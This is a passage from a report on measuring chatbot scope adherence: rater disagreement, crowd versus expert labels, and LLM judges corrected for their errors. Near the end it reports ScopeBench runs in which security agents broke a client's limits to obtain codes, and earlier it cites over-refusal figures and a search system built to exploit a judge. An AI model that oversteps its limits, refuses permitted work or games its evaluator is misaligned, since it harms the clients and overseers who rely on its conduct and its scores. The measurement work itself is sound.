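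In the first check of Mohammadi's pilot, Mohammadi's own labels matched an automated judge's on 28 of 30 parts, a kappa of 0.89. Both mismatches were correct answers with an unsupported claim attached, so Mohammadi created a separate verdict for such answers. In the next check, agreement dropped to 18 of 30 and kappa to 0.45. With written rules about where the new verdict applied, kappa rose only to 0.52 in a third check. The samples were small, and five of the twelve mismatches in the second check were Mohammadi's own mistakes. The pattern still makes sense, because it is easier to see whether a response answers a question than whether it slightly overstates its source, as when "many job sites prohibit bots" becomes "no".

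A handling contract avoids some of this by replacing one overall compliance grade with several smaller questions. For the reply about the blood test, an assessor decides whether it moved the appointment and whether it said how the tablets would affect the result. Evidence is mixed on whether smaller questions improve agreement. Clinical experts in *CQA-Eval* (2025) agreed more about whether medical answers were correct when they used fine-grained labels (chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 and 0.90) than when they used a coarse three-point scale (0.74). Their agreement about whether the answers communicated risks was low with both methods. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting a rubric into parts did not consistently bring automated judges closer to people. For two sets of essays, a single overall rubric did better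 than most of the split versions, possibly because the method for adding up the parts ignored their different weights.

COPAL's own results support using contracts, since its judge matched human labels much more often when it had the contract than when it had only the company's policies. Two language models that reviewed 120 of the contracts also agreed with each other on every one. However, the models were checking finished contracts, which is easier than writing one from the policy, and no real operator had the chance to object.

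When assessors use a contract, much of their disagreement is about the contract rather than the response. For the question about fasting before a blood test, one assessor's contract would require the assistant to pass on the standard instructions, and another's would forbid it. The two could agree on what a reply told the patient, but they would still score it differently until the clinic decided which list the instructions belong on.

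## Studies in which many people judged refusals and unsafe requests

Most scope benchmarks have at most three assessors per request, which is too few to show how people in general would divide. Suppose 60% of qualified assessors would label the clinic's fasting question in scope and 40% would label it out of scope. A majority of a random panel of three would choose "in scope" 65% of the time and "out of scope" 35%. All three would agree in 28% of panels, and the question would then not look contested.

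Researchers have used much larger panels to study whether chatbots' responses are safe. Safety differs from scope, but these studies show how people split on borderline cases and how much a chatbot's score depends on who supplies the labels.

### A hundred raters per conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 raters each, drawn from India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same rating. Of the remaining 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

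Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers combined the answers. Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would rate about 15% of safe conversations unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited the 123 raters to balance age and ethnic groups, and found that some groups agreed among themselves more than others. Latine raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but when agreement was measured by the share who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Only 13 multiracial raters remained after the quality check, so that comparison depends on few people. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of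 belief from careless rating and poor task design.

The largest gap was between the crowd and the company's own experts. A trust and safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The chatbot's rate of unsafe replies would therefore be 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's. These experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have used a stricter standard rather than applied the same one more accurately.

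### The same request in two contexts

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge a request differently when they know its context. They took 450 harmful-looking requests from an early version of SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and wrote two contexts for each, one meant to make answering safe and the other unsafe. The contexts follow the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who shares it, with whom and on what terms. About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 pairs of request and context, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page.

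Context had a statistically significant effect on the judgments (p < 0.0001), but the effect may have been small. With about 19,000 judgments, a difference of three percentage points between the two kinds of context would reach that significance level if the judgments were independent.

The data files in BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench* repository contain every person's vote, so a reader can tell an 11–10 split from a unanimous vote. The Stanford page scores seven language models against the majority label alone, so an answer that matches ten of 21 people lowers a model's score as much as one that matches none. The models matched the majority label on 78% to 89% of combinations. Sun and colleagues report notable mismatches in the safe contexts, particularly for commercial models.

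In *Safe for Whom?*, an exploratory study of chatbots' advice on health and finance, evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances gave identical responses significantly higher safety ratings than evaluators who knew them. Similarly, an assessor who sees only the question about fasting may label it differently from one who has read, two messages earlier, that the patient takes insulin.

### Agreement on what counts as a refusal

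People agree much better on whether a chatbot refused. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Two of three authors labelled each response from five model set-ups as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the three settled disagreements by discussion. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. The test is now mostly too easy for newer models.

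Three other studies checked similar judgments with three annotators each. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) covers 3,000 responses to dangerous prompts. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) covers 500 responses that an automated judge had classed as refusals, and *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured agreement on several judgments about the same responses. The table also includes the labels from *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, for which three authors read 50 responses.

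| Study | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Veto* | Whether a supposed refusal contained a substantive answer | 0.98 |
| Röttger and colleagues | Full, partial or no refusal | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| *SimpleSafetyTests* | Whether the response was unsafe | 0.83 |
| *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* | Whether the response refused | 0.74 to 0.82 |
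| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | Whether the response refused | 0.70 |
| *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* | Whether the response gave substantive help | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* | A structured score for the request's intent | 0.08 to 0.25 |

The three rows from the 2026 study are the easiest to compare, because the same people made the judgments. They agreed well on refusal, less well on help and barely better than chance on intent, which involved several fields and so more ways to differ. The *XSTest* figures may be higher than other people would achieve, since the annotators had designed the categories. Those figures also cover only the responses, and Röttger and colleagues decided for themselves which prompts were safe.

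*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has far more labels, but its dataset gives only one per response, so it doesn't show how people disagreed. The researchers wrote or collected 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. Six authors labelled 7,040 responses as fulfilment or refusal, and marked 30% as fulfilment. The labels are mainly for training and checking automated judges.

Xie and colleagues' definition of fulfilment is clear, which helps annotators agree, but it can produce a misleading score. A response counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even after an apology, and everything else counts as refusal. Mistral 7B fulfilled 67% of the plain requests but none of those written as ASCII codes. Xie and colleagues explain that most models failed to understand such requests and often produced nonsense, which the definition treats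 as refusal. An operator would therefore be wrong to take this score as evidence of caution, even if the annotators agreed closely.

### Crowd workers and an expert

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) needed to decide who should check 80,000 machine-written prompts that look harmful but deserve an answer. They had three crowd workers, one of the paper's authors and an ensemble of three language models label 100 prompts as safe or toxic, and they treated the majority of these five votes as the correct label. The author matched that label on 94% of prompts, the ensemble on 93% and the workers on 71% to 78%.

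The three workers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. Cui and colleagues attribute the workers' errors to a lack of knowledge. For example, the workers judged a request for "controversial methods for gaining wealth quickly" illegal, although day trading would be a lawful answer. Cui and colleagues chose the ensemble to check the dataset.

The scoring favoured the author and the ensemble, though, because when those two agreed they needed only one worker to form a majority. If the published 43% is the share of prompts on which all three workers gave the same label, then the author, the ensemble and one worker outvoted the other two workers on 19 of the 100 prompts. The workers made 76 errors in all (25, 22 and 29). None were on the 43 unanimous prompts, because three votes out of five decide the label. Each of the other 57 prompts had one or two mistaken workers, so 19 of them must have had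 two to bring the total to 76.

If the workers' majority label were treated as correct, the author would have been right on 75 prompts, the ensemble on 74, and the workers on an average of 81. The author may still have been right about most of the 19, as the example about wealth suggests. But the experiment cannot establish this, because the correct labels came from the same people and models being compared.

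In a second check, two experts reviewed 1,319 of the hardest prompts. One or both flagged 38 as unsafe, and they agreed on more than 97% of the set. The rare-label problem applies here too, because the experts would have agreed on 97.1% of the prompts even if they had never flagged the same one. Cui and colleagues considered about nine prompts debatable, such as one asking for ways to "legally bypass customs procedures", and kept them in the benchmark.

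### Judging harm and judging scope

Raters who judge harm rely at least partly on their own values, so two people can disagree about whether a joke is hateful without either having misread anything. Scope assessors have to apply the operator's text, which they can misread. The group differences that Aroyo and colleagues found therefore do not show that the same groups would disagree about what a clinic's policy covers, though they might for another reason, such as different experience of what receptionists do. The findings about refusals apply more directly to scope tests, because whether a chatbot declined is the same question whatever its reason for declining.

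*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, comes closer to measuring judgments of scope because its annotators judged each item against a written rule. In each of 13 language settings, ten people judged each of 80 items: 20 plain queries, 20 refined queries, 20 queries with an attack added and 20 responses. Each person saw the item, its risk category and the relevant rule. Individual judgments matched the dataset's labels 82% of the time overall, 88% for plain queries and 73% for responses.

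A language model had assigned those labels, so some mismatches may be its errors rather than disagreement among people. But the annotators had an easier task than scope assessors do. They received the one rule that applied, while an assessor reading a clinic's policy must first work out whether the fasting question falls under "appointments", "no medical advice" or both.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether a user has authorised an action and largely leaves out whether the action is harmful. It has 156 scenarios in which an AI agent could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled every scenario. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70 and each chose a different option on the other seven, so nearly half of the majority labels depend on a single vote. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for the four options and 0.54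 for acting versus not acting.

Pochampally built 12 pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the user asked for the action. In one pair, the agent could move a meeting after the user had either said "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or only asked it to check the calendar for conflicts and report what it found. When the instruction no longer covered the action, the annotators' votes for acting fell from 29 of 36 to 19 of 36, and most annotators still favoured acting in eight of the 12 scenarios. Ten language models showed a much larger drop, acting 78 to 100 percentage points less often. The models' responses seem to have followed the instruction's wording, while the annotators considered its purpose, although the pairs came from only three families of scenario.

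The models matched the majority label on 51% to 73% of the 149 scenarios that had one. Each annotator agreed with the other two 74% to 80% of the time, so the best model was almost within the human range. But a simple keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, scored 69% and beat eight of the ten models. The rule gave different decisions within only nine of 48 matched pairs, so it often matched the majority without responding to the features that were meant to matter.

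Using a single annotator's judgments instead of the majority's changed one model's score by as much as 25 percentage points. The ranking of the models changed much less, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. Search researchers found the same pattern when they changed assessors. The result here comes from only three annotators and one set of scenarios.

### Disagreement as error

One view is that each request has a correct label and that annotators disagree when somebody gets it wrong. Better guidelines, training and adjudication should then remove most of the disagreement. *SimpleSafetyTests* took this approach, which it calls the prescriptive paradigm. After several rounds of testing to resolve edge cases, its three annotators applied the guidelines instead of their own beliefs, and all three agreed on 92% of responses.

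Suppose 20 assessors label the fasting question and 12 choose "in scope". On this view, the team running the test should find out why the other eight disagreed and add a rule, perhaps that preparing for a medical test counts as medical advice. The assessors then label the question again, and all 20 choose "out of scope".

The opposite rule would have produced the same agreement, so a high kappa shows that assessors can apply a rule consistently, but not that the clinic would have chosen it. The way researchers ask for labels can also make consensus look stronger than it is. For the cultural norms in *ScopeBench*, annotators only confirmed or rejected a proposed label, and at least 93% of the labels that the builders kept were unanimous. When two people labelled 100 of the norms from scratch, their kappa was 0.78, which implies agreement on about 89% of that balanced sample.

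Still, some disagreement is plainly error. Aroyo and colleagues want to preserve differences of opinion, but they first had to discard 15% of their American raters. If three of the eight dissenters had skimmed the clinic's policy, their votes would not be evidence of what it means.

### Disagreement as information

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject the assumption that each item has one correct label, and treat disagreement as information about the item, the annotators and the task. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that researchers should keep variation in labels when they build datasets, train models and evaluate them. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how individual annotators would vote and letting developers choose whose votes count.

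For the fasting question, the test would record that 60% of assessors chose "in scope". This distinguishes the question from a plain booking, which nearly everyone accepts, and from a request for a poem, which nearly everyone rejects. The clinic can also see from the split that its policy is unclear.

A chatbot cannot give a 60% answer, however, so scoring it against the split can reward inconsistency. Pochampally uses the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a model's distribution of answers and the annotators' vote shares. An assistant that answers the fasting question for six patients in ten and declines it for the other four gets a perfect score, while one that always answers is penalised. The clinic would surely prefer the second, since it treats patients alike. Giving each response credit equal to its vote share avoids this problem, because always answering earns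 0.6 on average and the random mixture earns 0.52, but the test then rewards whatever most assessors prefer.

The more basic objection is that twenty crowd workers have no say in what a clinic wants from its own assistant. In a study of harm, by contrast, raters resemble the people a chatbot might offend or mislead, so their opinions are part of what the researcher wants to know. If another agency recruited people who had worked in reception, the share might be 80%, but the clinic would still want the same thing. The split is evidence about how readable the policy is to a particular group.

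### Disagreement as a matter for authority

TREC's rule that whoever wrote a topic has the final say could also apply to scope policies. The clinic's manager would then label the fasting question and, ideally, add the decision to the policy.

Some safety benchmarks already leave room for such decisions. Xie and colleagues divided their requests into 44 topics partly so that users of the benchmark could ignore those they consider permissible, such as legal advice. They also noticed that most earlier GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions rejected most requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o mostly answered them, in line with a specification that OpenAI published in May 2024. Refusing these same requests no longer followed the developer's policy. *CASE-Bench* labels every request about crimes against children unsafe, whatever the context, a decision its creators made themselves.

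This position suits scope better than harm, because a clinic can decide that its assistant will not discuss fasting, whereas a company cannot make an insult harmless by declaring it so. But operators often have not decided what is in scope. The clinic's manager may never have thought about fasting, and might give a different answer after a complaint. The head of reception and the clinic's lawyer may disagree, and someone has to determine which of them speaks for the clinic. A label decided during the test is also unfair unless the clinic adds the decision to the system prompt, because the chatbot would otherwise have to guess it.

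A test that treats the operator's label as correct cannot detect a clear but bad decision. Suppose the manager rules the fasting question out of scope to avoid legal risk. Every refusal then counts as a success, even if the patient then eats breakfast and has to come back another day. This risk is smaller under TREC's rule because searchers who define relevance too narrowly miss documents they need themselves, whereas much of the harm from a clinic's overly narrow scope falls on its patients.

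## Automated judges checked against people and against each other

Few evaluators can pay people to read every reply in a scope test, so many benchmarks use an automated judge to label adherence. The judge makes mistakes, so its scores mean little until someone has compared a sample of its labels with human labels.

Search researchers also need cheap labels. Judging the documents for one TREC track typically takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to Soboroff (2024) in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Language models are much faster and cheaper, but researchers have disputed whether they can replace the contractors.

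### Relevance judgments from language models

The case for automated judges rests largely on work at Microsoft. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge 3,000 topic-document pairs from a 2004 TREC collection and compared its labels with those of the original assessors. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts, which they made by switching five features on or off.

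Asking the model to rate a document's topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, and including the topic's narrative raised it by 0.06. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and asking it to simulate several judges lowered it by 0.13. Across 42 paraphrases of the best prompt, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and nothing in the wording explains why some did better. Choosing a prompt on a labelled sample still seems safe, because when Thomas and colleagues split the documents in half at random 1,000 times, the prompt that did best on one half always beat the basic prompt on the other.

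For comparison, Thomas and colleagues cite kappas of 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers who rejudged documents from the same collection, 0.58 for workers in a supervised laboratory, and 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors on other TREC documents. The comparison is rough because kappa depends on the mix of labels. Two-thirds of the documents in the GPT-4 sample were relevant, compared with less than 6% of those TREC's assessors had judged.

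Thomas and colleagues ranked 110 search systems by GPT-4's labels and compared the result with the official ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the measure. In earlier work by Voorhees on a different collection, human assessors' labels produced a tau of about 0.94.

Results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, are better evidence for automated judges. Judges' labels were compared with those of people who had made the search themselves and marked results as good, neutral or bad. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate. A model can therefore agree with the searcher more closely than other people do. However, Microsoft had chosen the prompt by how well the model's labels matched searchers' opinions. A clinic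 could do the same only if its manager first labelled a good number of requests.

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues published an open version of Bing's method in *UMBRELA* (2024). It prompts a model to grade each passage from 0 to 3, where 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query and 1 means it seems related but does not answer it. The original tests covered only the GPT-4 family, so *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) uses the same prompt with other models.

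The strongest claim for UMBRELA comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), which compares its labels, assigned by GPT-4o, with those of human assessors on 27 topics from a 2024 TREC track. Tau between the two rankings of 75 systems was 0.89, and the researchers concluded that automatic judgments could replace manual ones for measuring a system's effectiveness. But GPT-4o graded about 68% of the documents for these topics above 0, while the assessors graded about 48% above 0. The order of the systems again differed much less than the labels did.

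### Systems built on the judge's model

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalyzed the same data and found that tau fell to 0.51 among the top 20 systems. This means that rankings based on the model's judgments and the assessors' judgments put about one in four pairs of these systems in opposite orders.

This drop in tau shows that the overall figure of 0.89 is high in large part because it includes weak systems that any judge would put near the bottom. It doesn't show that GPT-4o distinguishes good systems less reliably than another person would. Tau would probably fall for a second human assessor too, since the best systems have similar scores, but Clarke and Dietz have no such figure for comparison. With only 27 topics, chance could also easily affect the result.

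Clarke's team designed a system to exploit the judge, and its result is harder to dismiss. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the top-graded ones in pairs. The system ranked fifth by the automatic judgments and 28th by the human ones.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every developer used UMBRELA to reorder results before submitting them. Tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.63 among the top 60 systems, 0.44 among the top 20 and −0.40 among the top five, where the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs of systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

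This simulation is an extreme case because it reordered the documents using the same labels it then used for scoring. Developers who used another model or prompt would gain less. The reordering also made the systems better by human judgment, so developers have a legitimate reason to do it. But the test can then no longer measure how much each system has improved.

Soboroff's more basic objection is that a search engine and an automated judge both predict which documents are relevant, so scoring one by the other measures how closely they agree. A system that finds relevant documents the judge missed gets no credit for them, so the test can't measure performance beyond the judge's own ability. Human judgments also limit what a test can measure, but Soboroff argues that search engines are meant to match people's judgments.

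In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues marked randomly chosen documents from TREC's pools as relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that, with random labels, systems scored higher if they returned the same documents as other systems. The best systems had succeeded by finding documents that others missed.

Soboroff accepts that the objection is weaker when the judge has information that the systems lack. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raises the same possibility and adds that a judge may be too expensive to run as a search engine. But the paper's main concern is that language models are not people, and that their judgments may differ systematically from those of real users.

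In a scope test, the objection applies more to scope labels than to adherence labels. A model that assigns scope labels from the clinic's policy does the chatbot's task with the same information. A chatbot built on that model would probably match its labels even where both had misread the clinic's intentions. A model that assigns adherence labels can be given more information, such as a list of what the reply must contain.

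### Later results on agreement and rankings

Other tests had similar results. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites taus of 0.8 and higher for rankings of whole lists of systems, but warns that automatic judgments may not reliably compare systems near the state of the art. The researchers hope eventually to use human labels only where the model has low confidence. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests how models built to reorder search results perform as judges, which illustrates Soboroff's point that reordering and judging are the same job.

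*NormasTCU* (2026) tests individual people in the same way as models. The collection contains regulations issued by Brazil's federal audit court, and up to four experts judged each pair of query and document. When systems were ranked by the share of relevant documents in their first ten results, the rankings based on language models' labels had taus of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking. Most individual experts' labels gave rankings close to the reference, but one expert's labels moved the third-place system down to ninth, so replacing a panel with a single person can also change the result.

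*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) reports that an automated judge can rank systems much as the reference labels do, even when it often disagrees with individual labels. The judge was Jev, a model that returns choices and scores instead of text and costs much less than large language models. Across four collections, Jev matched the reference labels exactly 52.9% to 64.9% of the time, and quadratically weighted kappa was 0.52 to 0.82. In the two collections where systems were ranked, tau was 0.90 to 0.93. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, and at least 94.5% of labels in each collection matched or were one grade apart.

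Language models produced the reference labels for two of the four collections, though an expert had reviewed one of the two sets. Agreement with these labels is therefore partly agreement between models. Fernandes and Pereira avoided this problem in the ranking experiment by using the two collections that experts had labelled. But when they used Jev to reorder search results, they scored the results on a collection labelled by a language model. The nDCG@10 rose from 0.33 to 0.63, and some of that gain could reflect biases that the two models share.

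These results support using automated judges to choose between search systems that differ clearly. They offer less support for using judges to measure how often a chatbot breaks its policy, because a judge can rank systems correctly and still get their scores wrong.

### Five judges of the same replies

Liu and colleagues provide the most informative audit of adherence judges. In their COPAL test, Gemini 3 Flash judges each reply against the request's handling contract. For the audit, people labeled 200 replies as correct or as errors, 50 from each of COPAL's four patterns, and found errors in 115. Liu and colleagues then compared five models' verdicts with those labels. The kappas in the table are calculated from their counts.

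| Judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's κ | Errors missed | Correct replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 0.62 | 30.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.59 | 0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 0.61 | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 0.67 | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 0.74 | 13.9% | 11.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 agreed with people almost equally often, but they tended to make opposite mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash missed 35 of the 115 errors and flagged only four of the 85 correct replies. GPT-5.5 caught every error but also flagged 38 correct replies. Gemini 3 Flash therefore underestimated the error rate at 42%, and GPT-5.5 overestimated it at 76.5%. The rate by human labels was 57.5%.

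Suppose the clinic's assistant moves the blood test for the patient with the iron tablets, then adds that some medicines can affect the results, so the patient should ask a pharmacist. A strict judge might count the added remark as medical advice, while a lenient one might pass it. An evaluator who knew only that each judge was right about 80% of the time could not predict whether either judge's score for the assistant would be too high or too low.

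DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 19 errors and flagged 19 correct replies as errors, so its error count was exactly right. These mistakes cancelled out because the sample contained roughly as many errors as correct replies. In a sample with few errors, the same judge would report far too many.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often two people would agree on these labels. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be on replies that people would also disagree about, so without that figure we cannot tell how close Gemini 3.1 Pro's 87% is to the best a judge could do.

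### A contract or the whole policy

Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same 200 replies using the company's whole policy instead of the contract. Agreement with people fell from 80.5% to 56.5%, and kappa from 0.62 to 0.21. A judge that called every reply an error would have agreed with people on 57.5% of them.

Almost all of the extra mistakes were missed errors. Gemini missed 73.9% of the chatbots' errors when given the whole policy, compared with 30.4% when given the contract, while the share of correct replies it flagged fell slightly, from 4.7% with the contract to 2.4% with the whole policy. With the whole policy, it had to work out which rules applied to the request and how they fitted together, which had also been difficult for the chatbots, and a judge that overlooks the same rule as the chatbot will pass the reply.

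Evaluators who give a judge only the system prompt may therefore undercount failures, and chatbots that share the judge's weaknesses may look better than they are. This comparison used one model, and a stronger one might depend less on a contract. A contract can also be wrong if its writer misread the policy. If it wrongly forbids the clinic's assistant to pass on fasting instructions, even a judge that applies it perfectly will mark a correct reply as an error.

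### Nine chatbots rescored

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge affects a benchmark's results by having each of the five judges score all nine chatbots' replies to 300 requests from COPAL. The table gives the average error rate according to each judge and compares each judge's ranking of the chatbots with Gemini 3 Flash's. The number of reversed pairs, out of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, is calculated from tau.

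| Judge | Mean error rate | Tau with Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.56% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.37% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.19% | 0.889 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.09% | 0.722 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.73% | 0.778 | 4 |

The error rate more than doubles between the first judge and the last, but no judge reverses more than five pairs, and no chatbot moves more than three places. An operator choosing between a strong chatbot and a weak one would usually make the same choice with any of these judges. But an operator that requires a chatbot to fail fewer than half of such requests might accept it using one judge's figures and reject it using another's.

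### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. Let t be the true error rate. Let the judge's sensitivity be the share of real errors that it catches, and its false-positive rate the share of correct replies that it wrongly flags. The judge will then report:

observed rate = sensitivity × t + false-positive rate × (1 − t)

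Solving for t gives:

t = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For GPT-5.5, this is (0.697 − 0.447) / (1 − 0.447), or about 0.45. The table below applies the formula to all five judges. The corrected rates are this report's calculations and do not appear in Liu and colleagues' paper.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed error rate | Corrected error rate |
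|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.6% | 4.7% | 32.6% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.2% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 11.8% | 46.2% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.5% | 22.4% | 55.1% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 44.7% | 69.7% | 45% |

The correction narrows the range of error rates from 37 percentage points to 11. Four of the five corrected rates lie between 43% and 46%, although those judges originally reported rates from 33% to 70%. Most of the disagreement about the error rate therefore seems to come from differences in how strict the judges are.

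The corrected rates depend on the human labels being right, since the formula corrects each judge towards them. The audit also covers only 115 errors and 85 correct replies, so chance alone gives each corrected rate a margin of error of roughly 6 to 11 percentage points, which could account for DeepSeek's higher figure.

The judges must also make mistakes at the same rate in the audit as in the whole test, which is somewhat doubtful. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 42% of the audited replies but only about 33% of all replies in COPAL. Balancing the audit across the four patterns would raise the expected figure only to about 34%. The difference may be due to chance, but if the audit favoured replies that the judge had flagged, the measured sensitivity and false-positive rate would both be too high.

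Finally, applying one correction to every chatbot assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Suppose two chatbots each answer 45% of requests incorrectly, and a judge catches 70% of both chatbots' errors. If it wrongly flags 5% of one chatbot's correct replies and 15% of the other's, the measured error rates will be 34% and 40%. Correcting both with the same formula would widen this false gap.

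Three of the five judges were also among the nine chatbots, and Clarke and Dietz cite evidence that language models tend to favour the output of similar models. The audit has only 16 to 24 replies from each chatbot, too few to detect such favouritism. Where judges ranked two chatbots in opposite orders, they may have treated the two unequally, or the chatbots may have had nearly equal scores and swapped places by chance.

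### Chatbots that rarely fail

Liu and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Flash's error rates as conservative, which is true only for chatbots that fail often, as most did in their test. The next table applies the formula for the observed rate to two of the judges, for chatbots with other true error rates.

| True error rate | Reported by Gemini 3 Flash | Reported by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 72% |
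| 20% | 18% | 56% |
| 5% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 5% | 45% |

Gemini 3 Flash overestimates a chatbot's error rate when the true rate is below about 13%, because nearly all replies are then correct and it wrongly flags 4.7% of correct replies. GPT-5.5 would report a 45% error rate for a chatbot that almost never makes errors.

The correction becomes unreliable in the same range. A clinic may need to know whether its assistant gives medical advice to one patient in a thousand or one in fifty. If Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes at the rates measured in the audit, it would flag 4.8% of replies in the first case and 6.0% in the second. But its false-positive rate comes from four mistakes in 85 replies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The uncertainty in the correction is several times larger than the difference the clinic wants to measure.

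### A benchmark that reports corrected scores

*ScopeBench*, which tests whether security agents keep within a client's limits, publishes both raw and corrected scores. Fixed checks first find the runs in which an agent submitted a code that it could get only by breaking the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 then judges the remaining runs.

The benchmark's builders first compared the judge with five human annotators on 100 runs. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.64. They were unanimous on 68 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Against the majority label on all 100 runs, the judge caught every violation but wrongly flagged nine of the 26 runs without one. Eight of those nine errors were on contested runs, where one or two annotators had also seen a violation.

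An expert then labelled another 100 runs from the benchmark itself, without seeing which agent had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge had flagged 50 of them. The expert agreed that 36 of these were violations and found none in the other 50. The judge's false-positive rate was 9.5% after adjusting for how rarely it flagged runs in the whole benchmark.

This rate is much lower than the 35% in the first comparison. The two samples differ in their runs, annotators and share of difficult cases, any of which could change the rate. It is therefore risky to use a false-positive rate measured on one set of cases to correct scores on another.

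The builders applied the same formula to the runs the judge had read, then added the violations the fixed checks had found. Every agent's corrected score is higher because the judge's mistakes in the audit were all false alarms.

| Agent | Stayed within limits, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large Thinking | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.8% |
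| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.4% | 38.1% |

The eight agents rank in the same order after correction, but Trinity's corrected score shows how the formula can fail at low rates. The judge flagged 9.3% of the Trinity runs it read, slightly less than its false-positive rate of 9.5%. The formula therefore gives a negative number of violations, which the builders' method raises to zero, so all 16 flagged runs count as false alarms. Yet the expert confirmed 72% of the flagged runs in the audit. If that share held for Trinity, about 12 of the 16 would be real violations. The builders treat the uncorrected scores as their main result and use the corrected ones to check how much the judge's mistakes could matter.

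### Agreement without the direction of the errors

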